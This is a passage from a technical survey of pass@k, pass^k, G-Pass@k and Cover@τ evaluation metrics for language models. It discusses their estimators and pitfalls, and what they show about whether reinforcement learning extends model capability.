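They also use more of the sampling budget on hard problems. For an idealised version of the task, they show that the best number of samples for a problem is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k − 1). This is largest at p = 1/(2k), so a forecast for k = 1000 should concentrate on problems that the solver gets right about once in 2,000 attempts. When checked against 10,000 real samples per problem, their forecasts were at least as good as those of earlier methods for every model, budget and k they tried. The uneven sampling helped on simulated data with a few very hard problems, but they could not isolate how much it contributed on real data.

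Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, show that any such forecast depends on its assumptions. With n samples per problem, the distribution of success counts determines pass@k up to k = n. Beyond that, solvers with different pass@k can have the same distribution of counts, and adding more problems does not help. For example, with one sample per problem, the two solvers with a pass@1 of 0.5 both get about half the answers right, so they can't be told apart however many problems the benchmark has.

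Singh and Singh used the 10,000 samples per problem that Brown and colleagues had published. They calculated how precisely an evaluation with 16 samples per problem could determine the failure rate at k = 1000, even with unlimited problems of the same kind. For Llama 3 70B on MATH, the largest failure rate consistent with the counts was about 2,600 times the smallest. The ratio was at least 1.5 across four combinations of model and benchmark. With 64 samples per problem, the range on MATH was only about 3%.

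They also tested the beta distribution as a forecasting model. On GSM8K it understated the remaining failure by a factor of at least 85. Llama 3 solved 126 of the 127 problems more than 20% of the time, but solved the last one only 13 times in 10,000 attempts, and a smooth curve fitted to all 127 problems cannot easily capture a single outlier. In the other three cases, the forecasts overstated failure by 4.5% to 29% compared with the upper end of the plausible range.

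One of their results bounds pass@k without a model. If a share u of problems remains unsolved after n samples, the unsolved share after k samples lies between u^(k/n) and u. For example, if 10% are unsolved after 16 samples, between 1% and 10% will be unsolved after 32, so pass@32 lies between 90% and 99%. These bounds ignore the error in measuring u, which Singh and Singh account for with a confidence interval.

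### Whether pass@k ranks solvers badly

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, argue that researchers should stop using pass@k because its rankings are unstable. They ran 11 language models 80 times on problems from each of four mathematics contests: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and BrUMO 2025. For each metric, they measured how many trials it took for the model ranking to match a reference ranking and stay that way, and they repeated this on 100,000 resampled versions of the data.

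The paper's own metric, Bayes@N, estimates each model's mean success probability with a margin of error. It needed an average of 44.2 trials for HMMT and 27.1 for BrUMO, compared with about 69.5 and 48.5 at best for pass@k. On the two AIME contests, pass@k often failed to match the reference within 80 trials. Bayes@N also did not converge reliably on AIME 2025.

Much of this result depends on the reference ranking, which orders models by average accuracy over all 80 trials. Hariri and colleagues prove that Bayes@N always ranks models in the same order as average accuracy, so the experiment measures how quickly average accuracy over a few trials comes to agree with average accuracy over 80, as it eventually must. Pass@k estimates a different quantity and can rank solvers differently even with unlimited samples, so a mismatch is not necessarily an error. The paper's simulation with known success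 probabilities has the same limitation, because it also treats the ranking by mean success rate as the true one. A fairer test would compare pass@4 over a few trials with pass@4 over many.

Part of the criticism is correct, even when both metrics agree on the true order of the solvers. Suppose one solver has p = 0.5 on every problem, another has p = 0.6, and each gets ten samples per problem. By the variance formula above, pass@4 needs about twice as many problems as average accuracy to separate them equally well, because both solvers nearly always succeed within four attempts and their pass@4 scores, 0.94 and 0.97, are close together. With p = 0.05 and p = 0.10, the two metrics separate the solvers equally well. Pass@k is therefore a poor way to rank solvers when k is large enough for most problems to be solved, but not at every k.

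Average accuracy also takes many trials to give a reliable ranking. In the simulation, two artificial models had mean success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 problems. Average accuracy ranked them correctly 83.7% of the time after 80 trials, and it took about 200 trials to reach 95%. Hariri and colleagues recommend giving models the same rank when the data cannot separate them. On AIME 2025, this gave 20 models 11 distinct ranks.

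They also object that pass@k has no exact formula for its uncertainty, but the variance formula above is one. Average accuracy is better for someone who wants to know how a solver does on one attempt. It cannot replace pass@k for someone who can check every attempt, because solvers with equal averages can have very different pass@k.

### Mistakes in the inputs

*A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) gives the right formula for the pass@k estimator but defines c as the number of correct samples among the k selected, when it should be the number among all n. In the example with ten samples, using a group of three containing one correct sample would give 0.3 instead of 0.533.

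The value of k can also be misleading when a solver filters its samples first. For each problem in the APPS programming benchmark, Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 samples, kept those that passed the three example tests in the problem description, and computed "filtered pass@k" from the remainder. On introductory problems, filtered pass@1 was 22.8%, compared with a raw pass@1 of 4.1% and a raw pass@100 of 20.2%. The filter is legitimate because the solver can see those three tests, but filtered pass@1 scores one answer selected from 1,000 samples rather than a single attempt.

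A more serious mistake is to use the number of unit tests as n and the number of passed tests as c. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, give the example of two submissions that each pass 40% of their tests. The formula gives a pass@5 of 0.976 for the one that passes 4 of 10 tests and 1.000 for the one that passes 2 of 5. Both submissions are wrong, since a program has to pass all its tests. The formula assumes n independent attempts at the whole problem, but the tests all check the same program. One attempt per problem is only enough to estimate pass@1.

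In a simulated benchmark with three artificial agents, ten tasks and eight attempts per task, the mistaken method gave pass@5 scores of 0.96 to 0.98, while the correct method gave 0.00 to 0.13. Jiang and colleagues call the corrected score reliability@k, although it still gives credit for a single success in k attempts. They also ran a real coding agent once on each of five software issues from SWE-bench Verified. It passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but fully solved only one issue.

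Jiang and colleagues describe the mistake as current practice, but the faulty function they analyse comes from their own evaluation framework, and they do not name a published leaderboard that contains it. It is not known how common the mistake is. Readers can check for it when a paper states how many attempts the solver made per problem, since the estimator cannot produce a pass@5 from fewer than five.

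## What success within k attempts shows

Pass@k counts a problem as solved when any of k attempts is correct, but a user still has to find the correct attempt. The score describes what the user gets only if a verifier is available during use as well as scoring. As noted earlier, choosing among Codex's attempts with unit tests found a working program for far more problems than choosing by the model's own probabilities. A programmer gets the higher success rate only if they already have the tests, and otherwise gets something closer to the lower one.

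When k is small, the user can act as the verifier. Someone who reads five suggested lines of code may well recognise the right one, but reading 10,000 would be impractical.

### Theorem proving and numerical answers

Formal theorem proving meets the verifier condition almost perfectly. The solver writes a proof in a language such as Lean, and a proof checker tests every step. The checker needs only the statement of the theorem, so it works just as well on a theorem nobody has proved before. One success in thousands of attempts is as useful as a success on the first try, apart from the extra computation.

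Papers on theorem provers therefore often report scores at a very large k. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in 2025, proved 82.4% of the 244 test problems in miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem and 88.9% with 8,192. Goedel-Prover-V2, from the same year, reached 88.1% with 32 attempts, without using its self-correction mode. That is only two problems fewer than DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved with 256 times as many attempts.

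The checker's guarantee covers only the formal statement. If someone translates a problem into Lean and accidentally includes contradictory assumptions, a prover can derive anything from them and the checker will accept the proof. A prover is more likely to find such a flaw with more attempts.

With numerical mathematics problems, by contrast, only the examiner, who has the answer key, knows which attempt is right. The AIME, an American school contest, asks for an integer from 0 to 999, and a solver that makes 1,000 attempts at one problem may produce dozens of different numbers. The solver's owner can take a majority vote, but that fails when the right number is rare. Pass@1000 on the AIME is therefore an upper limit on what a method for choosing among the attempts could achieve, and users can't get that accuracy in practice.

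Some numerical problems are easy to check without an answer key. In the Countdown game, the solver combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and anyone can check a solution by doing the arithmetic. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports that a model trained on Countdown by reinforcement learning solved 50.6% of the problems with one attempt and 66.6% with 16. With access to a tool, the figures were 56.6% and 74.0%. A user could obtain the 16-attempt scores because a short script can discard the wrong answers.

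### Two attempts for ambiguous tasks

Some benchmarks allow a few attempts because a question can have more than one reasonable answer, a reason unrelated to verification. In ARC, each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The examples sometimes fit more than one sensible rule, so ARC gives credit if either of two submitted grids is exactly right. The original 2019 version allowed three attempts. The ImageNet image recognition contest gave credit if any of five guesses matched the official label, since a photograph can show several objects but has only one such label.

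A second attempt at an ARC task barely helps a solver that guesses, because even a three-by-three grid with ten possible colours can be filled in a billion ways. ARC's two-attempt score is closer to top-2 accuracy than to pass@2, because the solver can choose two different answers, whereas the independent samples used in pass@2 might be identical.

### How guessing and faulty checks inflate the score

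With large k, luck can account for much of a score. A blind guess at an AIME answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, so the chance of at least one correct answer in 1,000 guesses is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. A verifier that makes mistakes can also inflate the score. If it wrongly accepts 1% of bad attempts, the chance that it accepts at least one of 100 bad attempts is also 63%. The table shows how quickly these chances grow with k.

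| Source of false credit | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing an integer from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| Guessing one of 30 possible answers | 3.3% | 28.8% | 96.6% | 100% |
| Verifier that accepts 1% of bad attempts | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 100% |

The middle row is a real case. In *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) examined a set of probability problems that had only 30 different answers among them. A general model with no special training on these problems reached a pass@k of 100% by 8,192 attempts. Instead of pass@k, they propose counting the problems that a solver gets right in at least a given share of its attempts.

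A faulty verifier can greatly inflate a benchmark score. Suppose a solver always succeeds on half of the problems and never on the rest, so its true pass@100 is 50%. If the verifier has an independent 1% chance of accepting each bad attempt, the measured score is about 82%. The inflation is much smaller when the errors are concentrated on a few problems. A verifier that accepts every bad attempt on 1% of the problems and none on the others also accepts 1% of bad attempts overall, but it adds at most one point to the score.

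False accepts also affect a user who stops at the first attempt the verifier approves. If the solver is right 1% of the time on a hard problem and the verifier approves 1% of wrong attempts, about half of the approved answers are wrong. The user can trust an approved answer only if the verifier's false-accept rate is far below the solver's success rate.

A solver that gives many different answers has more chances to guess the right number by luck than one that keeps repeating the same answer. This became important when researchers began using pass@k to decide whether a kind of training makes models more capable.

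### Base models overtake trained ones

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the standard way to train language models to reason. The model writes several solutions to each training problem, a script checks the final answers or runs unit tests, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. This method usually raises pass@1 considerably. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether it also lets a model solve problems that the original model, called the base model, could not.

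They compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Both versions received the same prompts, without worked examples, and used the same sampling settings. In most tests, both could write up to 16,384 tokens. The researchers drew as many samples per problem as the largest k they plotted, usually 128, 256 or 1,024.

The trained models led at small k, but in most comparisons the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at k = 128. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO, a common training algorithm, and tested it at three stages on 821 competition problems from Omni-MATH and the 500 problems of MATH-500.

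| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Pass@1 on Omni-MATH nearly tripled, while pass@256 fell by five points, or about 43 problems. The loss appeared gradually, and after 150 steps the trained model was only about seven problems behind the base model on Omni-MATH and five ahead on MATH-500. Yue and colleagues tested five other algorithms and got similar results. At k = 256, three of the six algorithms scored slightly above the base model on Omni-MATH, and all six did on MATH-500, where every score was close to the maximum. The crossover in these tables is therefore less uniform than the paper's general conclusion suggests.

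The researchers also compared which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Those totals alone are weak evidence of ability, since 1,024 random guesses per problem would be expected to solve about 19. The programming results are harder to explain by luck, because a program has to pass every unit test. In a range of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, all but one of which the base model also solved.

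To check for guessing in mathematics, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems, those that a model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On the grade-school set GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems that seemed easy to guess because the model sometimes got them right without any reasoning. Among the hardest of the remaining problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of six, and the trained model for four of six. These checks are small, but they show that the base model's rare successes were not all lucky guesses.

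Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce and does not extend what it can solve. Less varied output explains part of the loss in pass@k. When the researchers raised a trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A model trained on a stronger model's solutions, a method called distillation, did beat its base model at every k.

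In this argument, a model "can solve" a problem if at least one of its k attempts is correct. A problem that it gets right once in 1,000 attempts counts as solvable at k = 1,024, although on the AIME nobody without the answer key could pick out that attempt. With unlimited attempts, almost every problem would count. Yue and colleagues accept this and base their claim on values of k that are practical to run. Their result therefore describes what a model could achieve with a perfect verifier, and pass@1 remains the relevant score for someone who takes a single answer.

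### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that pass@k overrates base models because they often reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@k, counts an attempt as correct only if both the final answer and the written reasoning before it (the chain of thought) are correct. It uses the same estimator as pass@k. If four of ten samples have the right answer but only one of those four also has sound reasoning, pass@3 is 0.83 and CoT-Pass@3 is 0.30.

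Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as k grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@k, the trained model stayed well ahead up to k = 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. AIME 2025 is the better test because it took place after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and another contest set, AMC 2023, and there was none on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to the reinforcement learning data, which contained only mathematics problems with integer answers.

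There were too many solutions to read by hand, so a language model from DeepSeek with eight billion parameters judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues had it check each solution several times and reported results under three rules, which required approval in at least one, most or all of the checks. They also inspected some of the hardest cases by hand. Wrongly approving faulty reasoning would tend to help the base model, whose correct answers more often rest on such reasoning, so that kind of error cannot explain the trained model's lead. However, rejecting sound but untidy reasoning could explain it, because base models often write badly formatted solutions.

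Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding only answers makes sound reasoning more common on the training problems, if sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. The proof doesn't cover new problems, and they acknowledge that the assumption can fail when a model has a wrong habit that happens to give right answers. After 180 steps of their own training run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers still came with faulty reasoning.

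The prompt can also exaggerate the effect of training. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) tested a model before and after 100 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics. With thinking mode off, training greatly increased CoT-Pass@k at large k. With thinking on and a 16,000-token limit, the untrained model scored close to the trained one at large k, though training still raised pass@1 by 7.2 points and shortened responses by a quarter. The large-k gain with thinking off therefore came mostly from restoring abilities that the prompt had suppressed.

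### Which crossovers hold up

Two pass@k curves can cross by chance, and the usual error bars around each point cannot rule this out, because scores at neighbouring values of k come from the same samples. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) compares the two models on the same problems, analysing all values of k together, and accepts a crossover only if the trained model is clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one.

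He retested nine trained models at token limits of 3,000 to 16,000, including four that Yue and colleagues had studied. All four appeared to fall behind their base models, at k between 25 and 74. Only one passed his test, by less than 0.1 points, and it failed once he corrected for testing many models.

The token limit mattered a great deal because base models tend to write longer solutions, and a solution that reaches the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model trained by reinforcement learning, with its base model on 1,000 problems.

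| Token limit | Responses cut off, base | Responses cut off, trained | Trained model's lead at k = 1 | Lead at the largest k tested | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | 0.5 points (k = 64) | none |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | −1.1 points (k = 256) | visible but not established |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | −1.5 points (k = 64) | established |

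More than half of the trained model's apparent lead at k = 1 disappeared once the base model had enough tokens to finish. A low token limit can therefore hide a crossover, and Yang found on programming problems that it can also make trained models score below their base model. At 8,000 tokens, the two trained models led at k = 1 and never fell clearly behind, but at 2,000 tokens both trailed their base model at every k up to 64.

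For a cleaner test, Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data and gave every model 32,000 tokens and 128 attempts per problem. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts, but they were only two points behind at k = 128. The test did not establish a loss for two models with seven billion parameters.

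Yang then looked for its cause. Training had very different effects on problems of equal difficulty, which doesn't fit the obvious explanation that it makes easy problems easier and hard problems harder. The base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL, one of the two small models, solved the first in 105 of 128 attempts and the second in none.

Of the 1,060 problems, DeepScaleR failed to solve 33 that its base model had solved at least once, and it solved about 12 that the base model had not. On the problems they could no longer solve, the trained models usually finished their solutions and formatted the answer properly, but more than half of the attempts ended in the same wrong answer. On comparable problems that the models could still solve, the most common wrong answer made up 32% of attempts. For nine problems that ProRL never solved by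 itself, Yang also gave it the beginning of a correct solution written by the base model. Even when given the first 4,096 tokens, ProRL finished correctly only 17% of the time.

The variety of answers helps explain why base models catch up. In a controlled experiment, Yang trained a small model with GRPO, and the average number of different answers it gave to a problem fell from 18 to about four. In *Know Thy Reasoner*, Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) report that when models had a fixed total of 16 attempts, using some of them to refine earlier attempts mostly helped trained models, or at least did no harm, but left base models no better or made them worse. The researchers attribute this to the wider range of approaches that base models try when they start afresh each time.

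Yang tested the models in this experiment on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. Four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and ended 10 to 17 problems behind, though the final gaps were within the margin of error. Another version, trained to imitate reference solutions, was 24 problems ahead at k = 4,096 but gained only 12 points at k = 1, compared with 23 for GRPO. These results do not show that imitation is better in general, because it gave the model information that the reward signal does not contain.

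The experiments also show that, for a fixed total number of samples, testing more problems with fewer samples each can make a real loss easier to detect. For one comparison at 16,000 tokens, Yang estimated that 4,000 problems with 128 samples each would detect a real loss 88% of the time, compared with 49% for 1,000 problems with 512 samples each.

### Longer training and harder problems

The 2025 ProRL paper argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few subjects, and that longer training on varied tasks extends what a model can solve. On Yang's competition problems, however, the ProRL model was one of the two that fell behind at large k. It was 11.4 points ahead of its base model at one attempt and 2.1 points behind at 128.

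Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation that could reconcile these findings. They suggest that reinforcement learning keeps a model close to what it learned before, so it improves mainly on problems it can already handle. To test this, they sorted the training problems by difficulty and trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 512 steps on the full set, only the hard problems, or only the easy ones. The table gives pass@128 for each.

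| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on hard problems was the only option that beat the base model on any test. The gains were about one point on OlympiadBench and one problem on MATH-500, so they are weak evidence of new ability. The stronger finding is that training on easy problems lowered pass@128 on all three tests.

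When the researchers extended the training on hard problems to 2,048 steps, average accuracy and overall pass@k both fell because the model gradually lost the ability to solve easy problems. On the problems that the base model had never solved, pass@128 kept rising. Some of that rise would occur without learning, since a fresh set of samples from the base model would also solve a few of these problems. But such luck should help every trained version about equally, and the version trained on all problems improved much less. Longer training can therefore help a model solve more hard or unfamiliar problems while lowering its score on a benchmark full of problems it could already solve.

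### Agents that use tools

Yue and colleagues had suggested that models might learn more if they could interact with their surroundings. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with a seven-billion-parameter model that can search a small collection of texts. Their score, PASS@(k,T), is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use up to T rounds of searching. Extra rounds can help more than extra attempts. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model must first look up the director, so more attempts limited to one search each cannot replace a second search.

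The result reversed the usual pattern. On 100 questions that required two searches in sequence, the trained model scored slightly lower than the base model at one attempt, 33.5% against 36.3%. It overtook the base model at about four attempts, and at k = 64 it had solved 81 problems to the base model's 77. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training extended what the model can do. The trained model more often turned the texts it found into a correct answer, though it searched no more deeply than before.

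The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The trained model solved five questions that the base model did not, while the reverse happened once. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, the model gained three and lost three, which suggests how much such counts vary without any real change. Zhai and colleagues describe the five questions as beyond the base model at any number of attempts, but they gave it only 64 attempts at each. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 64 more than half the time.

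A comparison with imitation training is more convincing. A copy of the model trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200 training questions solved 73 of the 100 test questions. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitation model missed, and missed one that the imitation model solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. In Yang's mathematics experiment, imitation did better than reinforcement learning at large k. In both studies, the method that reduced variety most did worse at large k. Here, imitation cut the average number of different search sequences per question from 40 to 15, while reinforcement learning raised it to 46.

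These studies show that reinforcement learning can improve pass@1 while lowering pass@k. They all used models with at most 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems, so it is unknown whether the same happens in the largest models.

### Training for pass@k directly

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each attempt separately, so it optimizes for pass@1. Training can optimize for pass@k instead by rewarding a group of k attempts together. A correct attempt then adds to the reward only if all the others in the group are wrong.

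Pass@k is most sensitive to improvement on problems that the solver rarely gets right. If a solver's success probability on a problem rises slightly from p, pass@k for that problem rises by k(1 − p)^(k − 1) times as much. For k = 8, the factor is 7.5 when p is 0.01 and 3.8 when p is 0.1, but only 0.06 when p is 0.5. Compared with ordinary training, training for pass@8 puts more weight on problems that the solver gets right less than about a quarter of the time, and less on all others. Further improvement on a problem that it solves half the time barely raises pass@8, although a user with a single attempt still sees it fail half the time.

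The two aims can also require different behaviour on the same problem. Suppose a problem has two plausible readings, and the solver estimates that the first is right with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. To maximise pass@1, it should always choose the first, which gives 60% on both pass@1 and pass@2. To maximise pass@2 with independent attempts, it should choose the first reading 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time. This raises pass@2 to 76% but lowers pass@1 to 52%.

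Rewarding variety can also lower pass@1. Dragoi and colleagues tested a method that gives extra reward for correct solutions to which the model assigns low probability. On a set of integration problems, the resulting model's pass@1 was 44.0%, compared with 59.7% for ordinary GRPO and 49.7% for the untrained model. On five other kinds of mathematics problem, it was within a point of GRPO, so the loss varies with the task.

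In 2025, Christian Walder and Deep Karkhanis proposed changing the target during training, starting with a large k to encourage exploration and lowering it later to make the model reliable. They reported gains on both pass@1 and pass@k. There is less reason to lower k for a theorem prover that will always run with a proof checker and thousands of attempts, because the checker discards the failures.

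## Scoring success on every attempt

Pass^k is the probability that all k independent attempts at a problem succeed, averaged over problems. It suits uses where every attempt has to be right, such as an airline's automated booking agent. If the agent cancels the wrong flight for one customer in ten, the nine correct bookings do not make up for it. Pass@k gives full credit for one success in k attempts, which suits someone who can check the attempts and discard the bad ones.

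If a solver gets a problem right with probability p, its pass^k on that problem is p^k. With p = 0.9, pass^8 is 0.43, while pass@8 is 0.99999999.

### Origin and estimator

The score comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer service agents. In each task, the agent talks to a customer played by GPT-4, looks up records and changes a database while following a written policy. An attempt passes if the final database matches the expected one and the agent has told the customer everything required. The customer makes the same request on every attempt, but the wording varies.

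GPT-4o, the best agent in the 2024 tests, succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks with one attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. It must therefore have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and rarely on others.

To estimate pass^k, a scorer draws n samples per problem, counts the c correct ones and computes the share of groups of k that contain only correct samples:

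C(c, k) / C(n, k).

If eight of ten samples are correct, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three are entirely correct, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.467. This is the pass@k estimator with right and wrong answers swapped, and it is unbiased for the same reason. The web explainer *Pass@k vs Pass^k* gives the simpler formula (c/n)^k, which is too high on average. For a solver with p = 0.8 and ten samples, it averages 0.549, while the true pass^3 is 0.512.

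Pass@1 limits pass^k but does not determine it. Pass^k can lie anywhere between pass@1 raised to the power k and pass@1 itself. Of the two solvers compared earlier, both with a pass@1 of 0.5, the one that solves the same half of the problems every time has a pass^10 of 0.5, while the one that succeeds half the time on every problem has a pass^10 of about 0.001.

Dividing pass^k by pass@1 gives a measure that depends less on ability. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the customer service tests to Southeast Asian languages, does this with k = 3, so the ratio is the chance that two more attempts succeed after one success. A solver that always solves the same 10% of tasks and never solves any others gets a perfect ratio, so the ratio is only useful alongside pass@1.

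The notation pass^k is easily confused with pass@k. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, quote GPT-4o's retail result as a pass@8 of 25%, but its pass@1 is 61%, and pass@8 cannot be lower than pass@1. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, argues for pass^k because retries are impractical in that work, but by default it reports pass^1, which is the same as pass@1.

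### Allowing some failures

Under pass^k, a solver that fails once in 16 attempts gets no more credit than one that fails every time. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, proposed G-Pass@k, which adds a threshold τ between 0 and 1. It is the probability that at least a share τ of k attempts are correct. For one problem, the estimator adds up the groups with enough correct samples:

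Σ C(c, j) × C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k),

where j runs from τk, rounded up, to k. With eight correct samples out of ten, k = 3 and a threshold of two thirds, the result is (56 + 56)/120 = 0.933. A threshold of 1 gives pass^k, and a threshold close to 0 gives pass@k.

Liu and colleagues ran models 48 times on each problem of LiveMathBench, their own collection of competition and exam mathematics, and set k to 16. The strongest model, DeepSeek R1, scored 83.6% when at least half of the 16 attempts had to be correct and 69.5% when all of them did. The ranking of some models also depended on the scoring method. Qwen2.5-72B led Mistral Large by 51.7% to 41.6% with greedy search, but Mistral Large led by 32.9% to 29.0% when all 16 attempts had to be correct.

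Cover@τ, a similar measure from Dragoi and colleagues, is the share of problems that a solver gets right in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. It doesn't need a k. The share is 100% at τ = 0 and falls or stays level as τ increases. For a solver that succeeds half the time on every problem, it stays at 100% up to τ = 0.5 and then drops to zero. For a solver that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, it is 50% for every τ above zero.

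The scorer has to estimate each problem's success rate from a limited number of samples, so whether a problem appears to meet a sharp threshold depends partly on chance. For example, a problem with a true success rate of 0.7 will appear to meet a threshold of 0.8 in 38% of tests with ten samples.

### How Cover@τ determines pass@k

Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of the Cover@τ curve. For one problem, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This function is zero at p = 0, and its slope at any point τ is k(1 − τ)^(k − 1). Adding up the slope from 0 to p recovers the function:

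1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫₀^p k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) dτ.

The integral can run all the way to 1 if the integrand includes a factor that equals 1 when p is at least τ and 0 otherwise. Averaging over problems turns that factor into the share of problems with p of at least τ, which is Cover@τ. Therefore

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) × Cover@τ dτ.

The weights k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) add up to 1 and form the Beta(1, k) distribution. When k is 1, every weight equals 1, so pass@1 is the area under the curve. As k grows, the weight shifts towards small τ. For k = 8, half of it lies below τ = 0.083, so pass@8 mostly reflects how many problems the solver gets right at least occasionally.

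Applying the same steps to p^k gives a matching result for pass^k, with weights kτ^(k − 1), the Beta(k, 1) density. For k = 8, half of that weight lies above τ = 0.917, so pass^8 depends mostly on the high-τ end of the same curve whose low-τ end mostly determines pass@8.

The two solvers above show this with k = 2. The one that succeeds half the time on every problem has a pass@2 of 0.75 and a pass^2 of 0.25, while the other scores 0.5 on both. The area under each curve is 0.5, which is the pass@1 of both solvers.

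A solver whose curve is never below another's is at least as good on every pass@k and every pass^k. However, a solver can be at least as good on every pass@k even if its curve is sometimes below the other's. The solver that succeeds half the time on every problem leads on pass@k for every k above 1, although it solves no problem more than half the time.

### Rankings at low and high thresholds

Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five reinforcement learning methods to see whether the threshold matters for real models. For the Reasoning Gym test, they trained on simple equations and polynomial multiplication and tested on integration. For OMEGA, they trained on five types of mathematics problem and tested on different versions of those problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

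| Training method | Integration: pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 | OMEGA: pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 49.7 | 55.7 | 39.7 | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 59.7 | 66.0 | 48.7 | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| GSPO | 56.1 | 57.7 | 48.0 | 18.0 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| PPO | 57.9 | 60.0 | 55.7 | 18.4 | 22.7 | 13.7 |
| KL-Cov | 58.6 | 62.0 | 56.3 | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |
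| GRPO with a reward for unlikely solutions | 44.0 | 51.7 | 34.0 | 17.0 | 20.9 | 11.9 |

On integration, GRPO ranks first on pass@1 and Cover@0.2 but third on Cover@0.8, where KL-Cov leads. KL-Cov restrains training on certain tokens to keep the model's output varied. The Cover scores move in steps of a third of a point, which suggests 300 test problems. If so, GRPO leads KL-Cov by about three problems on pass@1 but trails it by 23 on Cover@0.8. The two methods are therefore nearly equal on pass@1 but differ clearly in how their successes are spread across problems.

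On OMEGA, KL-Cov leads at every threshold, but the order of the other methods changes. GSPO rises from fifth at the low threshold to second at the high one, although GSPO, PPO and GRPO are within about half a point of one another on pass@1. The base model falls from 14.9% to 1.1%, so it dependably solves almost none of the problems it can sometimes solve.

### Repeats and variants in *Humanity's First Exam*

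Recent models look very consistent or rather inconsistent depending on what the test repeats. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, layout or details and may also change the answer.

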